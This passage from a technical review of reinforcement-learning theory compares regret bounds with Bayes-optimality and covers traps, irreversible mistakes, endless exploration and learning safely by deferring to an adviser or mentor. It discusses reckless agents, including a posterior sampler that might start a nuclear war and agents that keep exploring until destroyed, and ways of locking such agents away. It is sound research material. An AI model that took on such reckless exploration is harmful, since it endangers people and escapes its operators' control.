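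The method works if the reward depends only on a fixed number of recent actions and the batches are longer than that number. It turns an external regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3). If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret, because the opponent might punish a particular opening move forever.

Policy regret is the right notion for an agent whose actions change its surroundings, because it compares what happened with something that could have happened. Regret as defined in this reference amounts to policy regret with every possible policy as a competitor, since each alternative policy acts in the environment from the beginning and the environment responds to it.

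Some bounds for Markov decision processes are less strict. They divide time into episodes and compare the agent in each episode with the best policy starting from the state its earlier behaviour led to. Suppose an agent has 100 episodes of ten steps each, and in the first it breaks the machine that produces all its rewards. It earns nothing in the remaining 990 steps, but this adds nothing to its regret, because no policy can earn anything from a broken machine. Its total regret is at most 10. Kosoy considers such guarantees unacceptable for tasks like surgery or controlling a spaceship, unless the agent can train reliably in a simulation.

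### Judging an agent by its own experience

*Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless makes a serious case for holding other agents' behaviour fixed. Morrill develops it in a doctoral thesis, *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2022). The argument starts from the fact that no policy is best against all other agents, particularly if they are also learning.

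Game theory offers two fixed prescriptions. A maximin strategy makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, which makes sense in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. With more players, it guards against the others all working together against the agent, which they may have no reason to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But a game may have several equilibria, and strategies from different ones may not work well together. For example, two people who meet in a corridor have one equilibrium in which both keep left and another in which both keep right, but they collide if each follows a different one.

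Morrill proposes that an agent should instead come to have no regret about what it actually experienced. Let π_t be the agent's strategy in round t and σ_t the strategies of the others. One chooses a set Φ of deviations, which are systematic ways of changing the agent's strategy. The agent is hindsight rational with respect to Φ if, for every deviation φ in the set, any positive part of the average gain

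(1/T) · Σ_t [u(φ(π_t), σ_t) − u(π_t, σ_t)]

goes to zero as T grows. This requires no assumption about how the others will behave. If the reward function never changes, an agent that meets the condition for all fixed strategies also comes to earn as much on average as the best policy.

An experiment in the thesis shows that the property can matter in practice. An agent plays matching pennies, winning 1 if its coin shows the same side as its opponent's and losing 1 otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails earns an average of 0.2 per round. Morrill compared exponential weights, also called Hedge, with softmax policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a policy in the direction that currently increases reward. Both approached an average of 0.2 per round in long games.

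The result changed when the agent could also forfeit, which always meant losing 1. Hedge still earned about 0.2 per round, but policy gradient fell to −0.15. Over a million rounds, policy gradient's regret was about 350,000, compared with about 1,000 for Hedge, even though Morrill had tried nearly 20,000 step sizes for policy gradient and used the best, while Hedge had a setting meant for the worst case. Policy gradient scales each adjustment by the action's current probability, so the probability of an action it has almost stopped using recovers very slowly, whereas Hedge can reverse a change as fast as it made it.

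The experiment is good evidence for guarantees that don't depend on the world staying the same. It doesn't bear on the dispute about external regret, because the opponent followed a set schedule whatever the agent did, which makes external and policy regret equal.

Whether always defecting against tit-for-tat is hindsight rational depends on what counts as a round. If each move is a round, an agent that always defects is perfectly hindsight rational with respect to fixed actions. But Morrill and colleagues also apply hindsight rationality to games with many moves, where a round can be a whole game. Suppose the agent plays the 100-move game repeatedly, and tit-for-tat starts afresh each time. The comparison now holds fixed the opponent's strategy, including its responses, so a hindsight rational agent must learn to earn about 302 per game. The method ignores only reactions that carry over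 from one game to the next, so it is well suited to separate encounters but poorly suited to a single long life in which earlier actions keep having effects.

The choice of deviations also affects how easily others can exploit the agent. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as playing B every time it played A. Hartline reports that a strategic opponent can manipulate some agents with low external regret to get more from them than it could by committing to a strategy and letting them respond optimally. Low swap regret prevents this. But swap regret still holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it doesn't help against tit-for-tat, where it counts any cooperation as a move the agent should have swapped for defection.

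### Long horizons and discounts near 1

A claim that an agent's regret becomes negligible must also specify a limit. One can let the horizon T grow or let the discount γ approach 1. Kosoy prefers the second. Her main objection is to a common kind of theorem that keeps the discount fixed and proves only that the agent eventually behaves optimally. She thinks this gives up most of the utility.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent becomes optimal after 1,000 steps. Everything after that point carries only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, of the total weight. The agent can therefore lose almost all the utility available to it and still satisfy the theorem. If γ is 0.99999, the first 1,000 steps carry only about 1 per cent of the weight. As γ approaches 1, the weight of any fixed learning period becomes negligible, but an agent that takes ever longer to learn still loses utility.

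A sublinear regret bound over a long horizon doesn't have this fault, since it counts early losses in full. If one agent satisfies the bound f(T) at every horizon, it also does well with discounting, because discounted utility is a weighted sum of the totals up to each step:

Σ_n γ^(n−1) · r_n = (1 − γ) · Σ_T γ^(T−1) · (r₁ + … + r_T)

Multiplying by 1 − γ, so that the largest possible utility is 1, shows that the agent's discounted regret is at most

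(1 − γ)² · Σ_T γ^(T−1) · f(T)

For f(T) = √T, this is of order √(1 − γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For such an agent, a good guarantee over long horizons therefore implies a good one for discount factors near 1.

The best behaviour can still differ between the two limits. Against tit-for-tat, the best policy for a known horizon defects in the last round. With discounting there is no last round, and cooperating forever is best whenever γ is above 2/3. Below that, the extra 2 from defecting now outweighs the discounted loss of 3 in the next round.

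Discounting also makes it natural to build a different agent for each γ, as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* does. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's normalised regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), but one has to set its parameters for a particular discount in advance. The theorem therefore covers a family of agents and doesn't imply that an agent built for γ = 0.99 would do well when judged at γ = 0.9999. The bound may also be uninformative at γ = 0.99 itself. There (1 − γ)^(1/4) is about 0.32, and the bound multiplies it by a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses, so it may exceed 1, the largest regret any agent could have.

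## How regret bounds and Bayes-optimality imply each other, and when they do not

A regret bound limits an agent's losses in every environment in a class, while a Bayes-optimal agent may accept a heavy loss in an environment it considers unlikely. Even so, if the class is learnable and the agent is patient enough, an agent that meets either standard also meets the other. The proof is short, and it also shows when an agent can meet one standard but fail the other.

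It is simplest to rescale utility so that the largest possible total is 1. Regret then also lies between 0 and 1.

### From the average to each environment

Bayesian regret, the average of regret under the prior, is a difference between two sums:

BR(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) · max_π′ V(π′, μ) − Σ_μ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The left-hand sum is the average utility an agent would get if it knew the true environment from the start, and it doesn't depend on π. The right-hand sum is the expected utility of π under the prior. A policy therefore has the lowest possible Bayesian regret exactly when it has the highest possible expected utility. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this equivalence in its definition of Bayes-optimality.

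Now suppose that the class is finite and that some policy π₀ has regret of at most ε in every hypothesis. Its average regret is then at most ε too. The Bayes-optimal policy π_w has the lowest Bayesian regret of all, so its Bayesian regret is also at most ε. Regret is never negative, because no policy can beat the best one for an environment, so good results in one hypothesis can't cancel bad results in another. Each hypothesis on its own therefore contributes at most ε to the average:

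w(μ) · Reg(π_w, μ) ≤ BR(π_w) ≤ ε

Reg(π_w, μ) ≤ ε / w(μ)

If an approximately Bayes-optimal agent falls short of the highest expected utility by δ, its Bayesian regret is at most ε + δ and its regret in μ is at most (ε + δ)/w(μ). For example, if ε = 0.001 and μ has prior probability w(μ) = 0.05, a Bayes-optimal agent has regret of at most 0.02 in μ, and an agent with δ = 0.001 has regret of at most 0.04. The argument only requires that π₀ exists, so nobody has to run it or know what it is.

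In general, the factor of 1/w(μ) in the bound can't be reduced. Suppose an agent loses 0.001 by running a test, whichever hypothesis is true. If it skips the test, it loses 0.02 under a hypothesis with probability 0.05 and nothing under the others. The average loss from skipping is also 0.001, so a Bayes-optimal agent may skip the test. Its regret under the improbable hypothesis is then 0.02, exactly the maximum the bound allows.

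The division also explains how the agent that always pulls the left lever could be approximately Bayes-optimal and still learn nothing. It gave a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the right lever pays, and over 1,000 pulls it fell short of the highest expected utility by just under 0.01. Dividing the shortfall by the probability gives about 1, the largest regret possible, so the theorem places no useful limit on this agent's regret. Allowing a shortfall of 1 per cent is a lax standard when the agent gives the important alternative hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent.

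The implication from regret bounds to Bayes-optimality is stronger than the converse, because it doesn't require dividing the bound by a prior probability. If a policy has regret of at most ε in every hypothesis, its Bayesian regret is at most ε under any prior over the class, so its expected utility is within ε of the maximum. Two people who agree on which environments are possible can therefore both regard the policy as approximately Bayes-optimal, even if they assign those environments different probabilities.

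### Infinitely many hypotheses

Kosoy published the general result in 2017 as Proposition 1 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and cited it in the 2018 description of her programme. It applies to countable classes, whose hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount γ, has regret going to zero in every hypothesis as γ approaches 1. If the class is learnable, a family of Bayes-optimal policies also has this property, under any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability. Kosoy calls this a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents. Her appendix proves the same for approximately Bayes-optimal agents, as long as their shortfall goes to zero.

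The proof for a finite class needs a small change here, because at any given γ the learning policy may still do badly in infinitely many hypotheses. For any ε > 0, we can set aside improbable hypotheses with a total probability below ε so that only finitely many remain. Once γ is close enough to 1, the learning policy has regret of at most ε in each of the remaining hypotheses. In the others its regret is at most 1, which adds at most ε to the average. Its Bayesian regret is therefore at most 2ε, so the Bayes-optimal agent's regret in μ is at most 2ε/w(μ). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret in each hypothesis goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

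The prior must give every hypothesis a positive probability because performing terribly in a world the agent considers impossible doesn't lower the reward it expects. The class must be countable for a similar reason. If a lever's chance of paying could be any number between 0 and 1, an evenly spread prior would give each exact number a probability of zero, and the argument requires dividing by that probability. Grouping similar hypotheses often fixes this, since an agent that does well on average over a narrow range of chances must do well for most of them, but the proposition itself doesn't cover this case.

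Kosoy also proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To learn the whole class, one lists its hypotheses, starts with a policy that learns the first few, and switches to policies that learn more of them as γ approaches 1, making each switch only once the new policy's regret is small. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* applies this result to lever problems. With finitely many hypotheses, an agent can learn by pulling the lever with the best record and trying the others less and less often. Every countable class of lever problems is therefore learnable, and by Proposition 1 a Bayes-optimal agent learns it too.

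This is a convenient way to prove something about Bayes-optimal agents, whose behaviour is usually too complicated to work out. Dynamic programming can in principle compute it for levers, but *bandit theory part i* (2016) notes that the state space is potentially huge. For the same reason, a real algorithm is more likely to achieve low regret than to be the best one possible, so *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* prefers theorems about every policy with low regret to theorems about the Bayes-optimal policy alone.

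Proposition 1 gives a much weaker guarantee about speed. Under AIXI's prior, a 20-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million. This argument therefore guarantees regret of at most 0.02 under that hypothesis only if ε + δ is below about 0.00000002, and each additional bit halves that threshold. Direct proofs can give far better bounds. For example, the limit on wrong guesses in Solomonoff induction grows only in proportion to the length of the program. Proposition 1 can show whether a Bayes-optimal agent eventually learns, but determining how soon requires a bound for the particular class.

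### An agent too impatient to learn

An example with two levers shows why the result concerns the limit as γ approaches 1. The agent knows that one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried the other. With probability q the untried lever always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0, so the agent can find out which by pulling it once.

If the agent never tries the unknown lever, its utility is 0.5. If it tries it at once, then with probability q it finds a better lever and earns 1. With probability 1 − q it gets nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every later one, which is worth γ/2. Trying is therefore better if

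q + (1 − q) · γ/2 > 1/2

which simplifies to

q > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 9.1 per cent, and at γ = 0.99 it is 0.99 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 tries the unknown lever and one with γ = 0.9 does not. The less patient agent will never try it, because it learns nothing from pulling the known lever and so faces the same choice at every step. If the unknown lever does pay 1, this agent earns half of what it could have.

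The less patient agent chooses correctly by its own standard. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all the steps add up to 10. A good lever would bring the agent an extra 5 before rescaling, but its probability is 5 per cent, so the expected gain is only 0.25. A bad lever would lose it 0.5 once, and its probability is 95 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.475. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so the expected gain rises to 2.5 while the expected loss stays at 0.475.

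Trying the lever once leads to a regret of at most (1 − γ)/2, whether or not the lever is good. By the general theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent's regret is therefore at most (1 − γ)/(2q) if the lever is good. An agent that never tries the lever has a regret of 0.5 in that case, so the theorem rules out this behaviour for a Bayes-optimal agent when (1 − γ)/(2q) is below 0.5. For q = 5 per cent, this means γ above 0.95, which is close to the true threshold of about 0.947.

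Patience works because trying the lever causes only a one-time loss, which matters less as the future gets longer. It wouldn't help the agent that avoided raising its arm, because the loss it was trying to avoid would last forever.

The unknown lever could show that Bayes-optimality is too weak a standard, since it allows a regret of 0.5, or that a regret bound is too strict for an agent with a short future, since at γ = 0.9 the agent could reduce that regret only by lowering its expected utility. The second reading seems fairer to this agent. Someone with ten days left in a town might sensibly eat at a restaurant she knows and never discover a better one. But the limit theorem is not evidence that such an agent learns, and anyone applying it to an actual agent should work out what it implies at that agent's discount and prior.

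### The least favourable prior

There is another connection between the two standards, which holds at a fixed discount. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) states it for lever problems in which the levers can change over time. Under suitable conditions, the best worst-case regret that any policy can achieve equals the lowest Bayesian regret under the prior that makes this number largest:

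min_π max_μ Reg(π, μ) = max_w min_π BR_w(π)

The prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called the least favourable prior.

One half of the equality holds because a policy's worst-case regret is at least as large as its average regret under any prior. If every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least 0.04 under some prior, then no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.04. The other half comes from treating the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, nature chooses an environment, and the agent's regret is its loss and nature's gain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives the equality, because it says that when both players in such a game may choose at random, neither gains from knowing the other's probabilities before choosing.

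For example, with the unknown lever at γ = 0.9, the agent can commit to trying the lever at once or to never trying it, or it can choose between these at random, trying the lever with probability 10/11.

| | Regret if the lever pays 1 | Regret if it pays 0 | Average regret at q = 5% | Average regret at q = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0455 |
| Try at once | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0455 |
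| Try with probability 10/11 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 |

The agent that chooses at random has the lowest worst-case regret, 0.0455. The least favourable prior is q = 1/11 (9.1 per cent), where a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between trying and not trying. The lowest Bayesian regret under that prior is also 0.0455, as the theorem implies.

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis, 2014) connects the existence of a solution to such games with an equalising policy, which does equally well whatever nature chooses and is optimal for some belief. Trying the lever with probability 10/11 is such a policy. However, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasises that a policy can be Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior without minimising worst-case regret. For example, never trying the lever is Bayes-optimal at q = 1/11, but its worst-case regret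 is 0.5, eleven times the minimum.

The equality can fail if the agent can't choose at random, even for the two noiseless levers. Whichever lever the agent pulls first could be the wrong one, so its worst-case regret is one pull, while its Bayesian regret is never more than half a pull. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* assumes, among other things, finitely many possible outcomes, and notes that weaker conditions require more advanced mathematics. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of the equality for finitely many Markov decision processes but leaves open whether it extends to some uncountable families of priors.

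The equality also fails for the shortfall from Bayes-optimality, the δ in approximate Bayes-optimality. An agent that knows the prior can reduce its shortfall to zero, but an agent that must choose a policy before nature chooses the prior generally can't. With the unknown lever at γ = 0.9, the second agent can't guarantee a shortfall below 0.0455.

The minimax relation is useful for proving both lower and upper bounds on regret. A single well-chosen prior is enough to show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a certain level. In the other direction, if for every prior there is a policy with low Bayesian regret, then a single policy has low regret in every environment, even if nobody has found it.

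Androulakis also considers using a worst-case, or least favourable, prior when an agent doesn't know which prior to adopt. This isn't convincing as an account of what to believe, because the prior changes with the agent's patience. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the least favourable probability that the unknown lever is good falls from 9.1 to 0.99 per cent, even though the agent has learned nothing about the lever. The prior is chosen to make the agent's problem as hard as possible, so it doesn't express evidence about the world.

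### Ignorance and chance

Regret depends on the list of hypotheses. So far we have taken that list as given, but whoever states the problem has to choose it. Suppose a factory picks one machine in 20 at random and gives it a good unknown lever. We can describe this with two hypotheses, one for each kind of machine, and a prior of 5 and 95 per cent, so that the agent doesn't know which kind it faces. We can also describe it as a single environment in which a hidden random draw happens before the first step, so that the agent is playing a game of chance.

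Every policy leads to the same observations with the same probabilities under both descriptions, so its expected utility is the same, but its regret can differ. With two hypotheses, regret is measured against an agent that knows which kind of machine it has and therefore earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 on average. With a single environment, the comparison agent knows only the odds, and at γ = 0.9 it never tries the unknown lever and earns 0.5. An agent that never tries the lever therefore has a Bayesian regret of 0.025 with two hypotheses and zero with a single environment.

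To see what changes in general, write V* for the highest expected utility under the prior, V(π) for the expected utility of π, and I for the average utility of an agent that knows the true hypothesis from the start. Then

BR(π) = (V* − V(π)) + (I − V*)

The left-hand bracket is the shortfall from Bayes-optimality, which doesn't depend on how one divides the uncertainty into hypotheses. The right-hand bracket is the average value of being told the true hypothesis. It is zero when there is only one hypothesis, and splitting a hypothesis into several never decreases it. Because this bracket is the same for every policy, the division can affect whether a policy's Bayesian regret is small, but not which of two policies has the lower regret.

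The formula also implies that a finite class, with a positive probability for each hypothesis, is learnable exactly when the value of the tip goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For the factory's machines, the value falls from 0.025 at γ = 0.9 to 0.00475 at γ = 0.99, because a patient agent loses little by finding out for itself.

The choice of description can greatly change an agent's regret, as in guessing the tosses of a fair coin. If the tosses are treated as random, every guesser has zero regret. If each possible sequence of tosses is a separate hypothesis, the comparison agent knows the sequence and is always right, so every guesser has an average regret of half a point per toss, however long the game lasts. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that the choice also affects what counts as an irreversible mistake. Suppose one of two buttons leads to heaven and the other to hell. An agent that doesn't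 know which is which may be unable to avoid large regret, but if a coin toss inside the environment determines where each button leads, pressing either one is optimal.

The same device would let AIXI pass a regret test trivially. We can treat its whole prior as a single environment that picks a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and then runs it. AIXI is by definition optimal for that environment, so its regret is zero, but this only restates that AIXI is Bayes-optimal. A regret bound is informative about learning only if the class has separate hypotheses for the facts the agent is supposed to learn.

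Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses both descriptions for an agent that can let an adviser choose its action at any step. Her main theorem assumes that the adviser in some sense knows the true environment, an assumption she calls unrealistic. To weaken it, she combines all the environments the adviser considers possible into one, weighted by the adviser's beliefs. An agent with low regret in this combined environment comes close to the highest expected utility that the adviser's beliefs allow. The agent's prior has to treat those beliefs as calibrated, so that what the adviser considers 5 per cent likely is true 5 per cent of the time.

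This result doesn't guarantee that the agent does well in its actual environment. To guarantee that, Kosoy also assumes that the environments the adviser considers possible form a learnable class. The link between the two standards then implies that the agent's regret goes to zero in each of these environments. For example, if the adviser thinks one machine in 20 has a good lever, a sufficiently patient agent will do nearly as well as possible whether or not its machine has one.

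Expected utility is therefore the safer standard for comparing two policies under an agreed prior, because redescribing the problem can't change the result. But expected utility can't show that an agent would do well in its actual environment. Regret can, but the result depends on what we assume the comparison agent knows. A sensible rule is to count something as ignorance if experience could reveal it in time to be useful, as with the unknown lever, and as chance if nothing could, as with future coin tosses. The rule works less well for the two buttons, because somebody might know their labels, and treating the labels as chance would remove the regret without making the agent any safer.

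## Checking for irreversible mistakes

A regret bound must hold in every environment of its class, so a single pair of environments can make the bound impossible. Anyone who judges a theory by its regret bounds should look for such a pair first, because if one exists, no learning method can achieve the bound.

### Two buttons

An agent must press one of two buttons at its first step. One gives +1 per step for ever and the other −1, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand tells them apart. In environment L the left button is the good one, and in environment R the right. (Rewards run from −1 to 1 here instead of from 0 to 1, which doubles the regret.)

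Suppose a policy presses left with probability p. This probability is the same in both environments, because the agent has seen nothing yet. The best policy for either environment earns T, so

Reg_T(π, L) = T − [pT − (1 − p)T] = 2(1 − p)T

Reg_T(π, R) = T − [(1 − p)T − pT] = 2pT

The two regrets add up to 2T whatever p is, so at least one of them is T or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes both exactly T. If the two environments are equally likely, Bayesian regret is half the sum, which is T for every policy. The agent can't lower it by learning, because the first informative observation comes after the only choice that matters.

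A Bayes-optimal policy still exists. If the agent gives L and R equal probability, every policy has an expected utility of 0, so all of them are Bayes-optimal. If it gives L a probability of 0.6, pressing left is Bayes-optimal, with an expected utility of 0.2T, but has a regret of 2T in R.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses an example like this to show why AIXI has no regret bound. Very short programs can simulate both environments, so both belong to the class of all computable environments. Therefore, no agent has a sublinear regret bound over that class.

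The same calculation can serve as a check on any other class. One looks for two hypotheses that lead to the same observations up to an early choice. If taking some option then costs a per step for good in one environment, and refusing it costs b per step in the other, worst-case regret is at least about

T · ab / (a + b)

For the buttons, a and b are both 2, which gives T. For the agent that was afraid to raise its arm, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, which gives 0.0099T. This is small but still grows in proportion to time.

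An irreversible mistake is called a trap. For Markov decision processes, Kosoy defines traps by the average reward the agent can still obtain after an action, in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An action is safe if no alternative would leave more reward obtainable. Breaking a machine that takes 100 steps to repair is therefore safe, since 100 steps are a negligible part of a long enough future. At γ = 0.99, however, those steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight, so for a real agent the difference between a trap and a serious but reversible mistake is a matter of degree. An unavoidable disaster, such as the eventual heat death of the universe, is not a trap, because every action leads to it.

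### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Most regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A mistake then loses the agent at most the reward it could have earned in the time it takes to get back. If getting back takes 50 steps and the agent makes 20 mistakes while it learns, it loses at most 1,000 steps' worth of reward, however long it runs. The two-button example violates the assumption because the agent can't get back after pressing the bad button.

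*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* remarks that people can't return from jumping off a cliff. Other agents make more actions irreversible because they remember them. Someone who has lied to a colleague can't return to the state in which the colleague had never heard the lie. If the person who lied could erase the colleague's memory, the usual learning theory would fail for other reasons.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming reversibility is riskier than many other simplifying assumptions, because it leads an algorithm to disregard catastrophic failure. By comparison, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise usually does only slightly worse with another. Dividing time into episodes, so that earlier damage doesn't count, has the same drawback as assuming reversibility. Kosoy observes that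 algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, over sufficiently general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Settling for eventual optimality

One can also ask for less than a regret bound. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, it comes to do as well as possible from wherever it then is:

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here h_t is the history up to step t, V* is the highest discounted utility any policy could still get after that history, and V^π is what the agent's own policy gets.

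Leike and colleagues prove that posterior sampling meets this condition on average for any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable ones. A posterior sampler draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis over about the period in which its discounting gives rewards significant weight, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains informally why this works. Some hypotheses lead to behaviour that is nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others overestimate the available reward, and the agent discovers this by acting on them. The rest underestimate it, and they lose weight whenever the agent draws a good hypothesis and earns more than they predicted.

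In the two-button example, the condition is trivially met. After pressing the bad button, the agent gets −1 per step, but no policy could do better from there, so it behaves optimally from the second step onwards. Leike and colleagues also obtain a sublinear regret bound, but only by assuming recoverability, which they call unavoidable. Recoverability essentially means that no early mistake permanently lowers what the agent can still achieve.

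Asymptotic optimality also encourages recklessness. The agent that gives the hell world a probability of 0.02 keeps its arm down if it is Bayes-optimal. A posterior sampler with the same beliefs draws the ordinary world with probability 0.98 and raises its arm at once. In the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's programme, the critic who favoured a fixed prior gave the example of a posterior sampler that thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that nuclear war would be beneficial. It would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it drew a hypothesis. After 20 draws without new evidence, the chance of war would be 64 per cent. Kosoy replied that a suitable agent would presumably discard the improbable hypothesis before acting on it, but she only suggested a way to formalise this.

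Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent certain to become optimal in every computable environment must keep exploring for ever. They assume that nothing the agent can do in its true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Suppose the best behaviour it has found earns 0.9 per step. Some other computable environment fits everything the agent has observed but gives 1 per step after an untried sequence of actions. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it has to try the sequence. However many sequences it tries, there is always another such environment.

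If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 attempts. The theorem is that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to give it more than a negligible chance of happening. The theorem covers the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated".

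The word "incapacitated" makes the second outcome sound worse than it has to be, since it also covers an agent whose operators have securely locked away everything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues defend the term by pointing out that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction has usually lost many other abilities too. Even on a charitable reading, such an agent is safe because of the locks and would have kept exploring without them. This is strong evidence against asymptotic optimality over all computable environments as a definition of good agency.

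### Asking someone who knows the dangers

An agent can learn about dangers without trial and error if somebody can warn it. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any step over to an adviser, watch what the adviser does and learn from it.

Her theorem assumes that, in every state, the adviser takes only safe actions and has a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The adviser can otherwise be quite incompetent. For example, an adviser who pulls one of ten harmless levers at random meets both assumptions for any ε below 0.1, but an agent that always delegated to this adviser would never learn to prefer the best lever.

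The agent has N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser. It starts with equal odds and uses a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. It draws a hypothesis and works out the best action for it.
2. It takes that action only if, under every hypothesis it still entertains, the adviser would sometimes take it too. Otherwise it delegates the step.
3. It updates its beliefs, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

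With the two buttons, neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates and the adviser presses the good button. In longer problems, the agent delegates less and less as the evidence eliminates hypotheses. Discarding hypotheses keeps the agent from delegating forever because of a far-fetched danger, but there is a small chance that it discards the true one.

The bound on normalised regret is

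C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. The number of delegations grows only in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so it becomes a negligible share of the steps.

These figures are far from practical. Suppose C and τ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and there are ten actions. To guarantee regret below a tenth of the largest possible, an agent with two hypotheses needs a discount that corresponds to about 18 million steps. With ten hypotheses, it needs nearly a trillion. The theorem shows that low regret is possible in a world with traps, but not that an agent could achieve it in a reasonable time. The theorem also requires finitely many states.

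*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction, since a real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. The paper's agent predicts what a human mentor would do in the current state, then looks for the most similar earlier state in which the mentor demonstrated that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. The method assumes that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation.

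The proof first deals with catastrophe. A fatal mistake can ruin all T steps, so the agent's regret is at most about T times its total excess risk compared with the mentor. For example, a total excess risk of 0.1 per cent over 10,000 steps gives a regret of at most about 10. For regret to be sublinear, the total risk over the game, not just the risk per step, must therefore go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues show that it does, while the agent asks for help less and less often.

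If describing a state takes n numbers, both the regret and the number of requests for help are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Cutting the regret per step tenfold therefore requires a game 10,000 times longer when n is 1, and 10²² times longer when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that their agent needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which nobody yet knows how to build.

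Their agent's regret is also measured against the mentor, not the best policy, so the agent has zero regret if it copies the mentor in pressing the bad button. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser, but only because she assumes that the adviser never enters a trap.

Another participant in the 2018 discussion doubted that any adviser could meet that assumption once the agent began to change the world. A person who can run a household safely might not act safely halfway through the construction of a nuclear reactor the agent had designed. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would learn to keep as well. An adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either. The participant thought this amounted to requiring the agent to make its plans transparent. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage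 in having transparency arise from the set-up itself. She had no formal analysis of the idea.

### Starting from actions known to be safe

When no adviser is available, the agent may still know one safe action. Always taking that action prevents ruin but not regret. Suppose the agent with the two buttons can also wait, for a reward of 0 per step. If it waits forever, it never presses the bad button, but its regret is T in both environments. To do better, it needs a way to learn about the risky options without incurring the full loss they can cause.

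One way to guard against irreversible mistakes is to limit how quickly things can get worse. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that receives a new case in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or applies a ready-made policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in the most familiar case, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that case, so at distance d it can't lose more than L · d.

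The agent abstains in every case further away than about ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. In closer cases, it applies the policy until the results in a small region show that the policy does harm there. With a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so if L is 1, an early mistake loses at most about 14 out of a possible million. The agent's regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of cases, because cases beyond the limit make up a shrinking share of the total as T grows.

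If every case lies at distance T from the familiar one, the agent faces the two-button problem again. It could lose nearly L · T by trying once or forgo T by always abstaining, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no agent has sublinear regret. They also concede that even the worst single loss in their model becomes tolerable in a long enough game. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover traps, where the loss grows with the length of the game.

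Other methods begin with a safe baseline policy and use its margin of safety. Suppose the agent's expected damage in each episode must not exceed 0.10, the baseline causes 0.05, and an untested policy could cause at most 1. The agent may then use the untested policy with probability λ as long as

0.05 · (1 − λ) + λ ≤ 0.10

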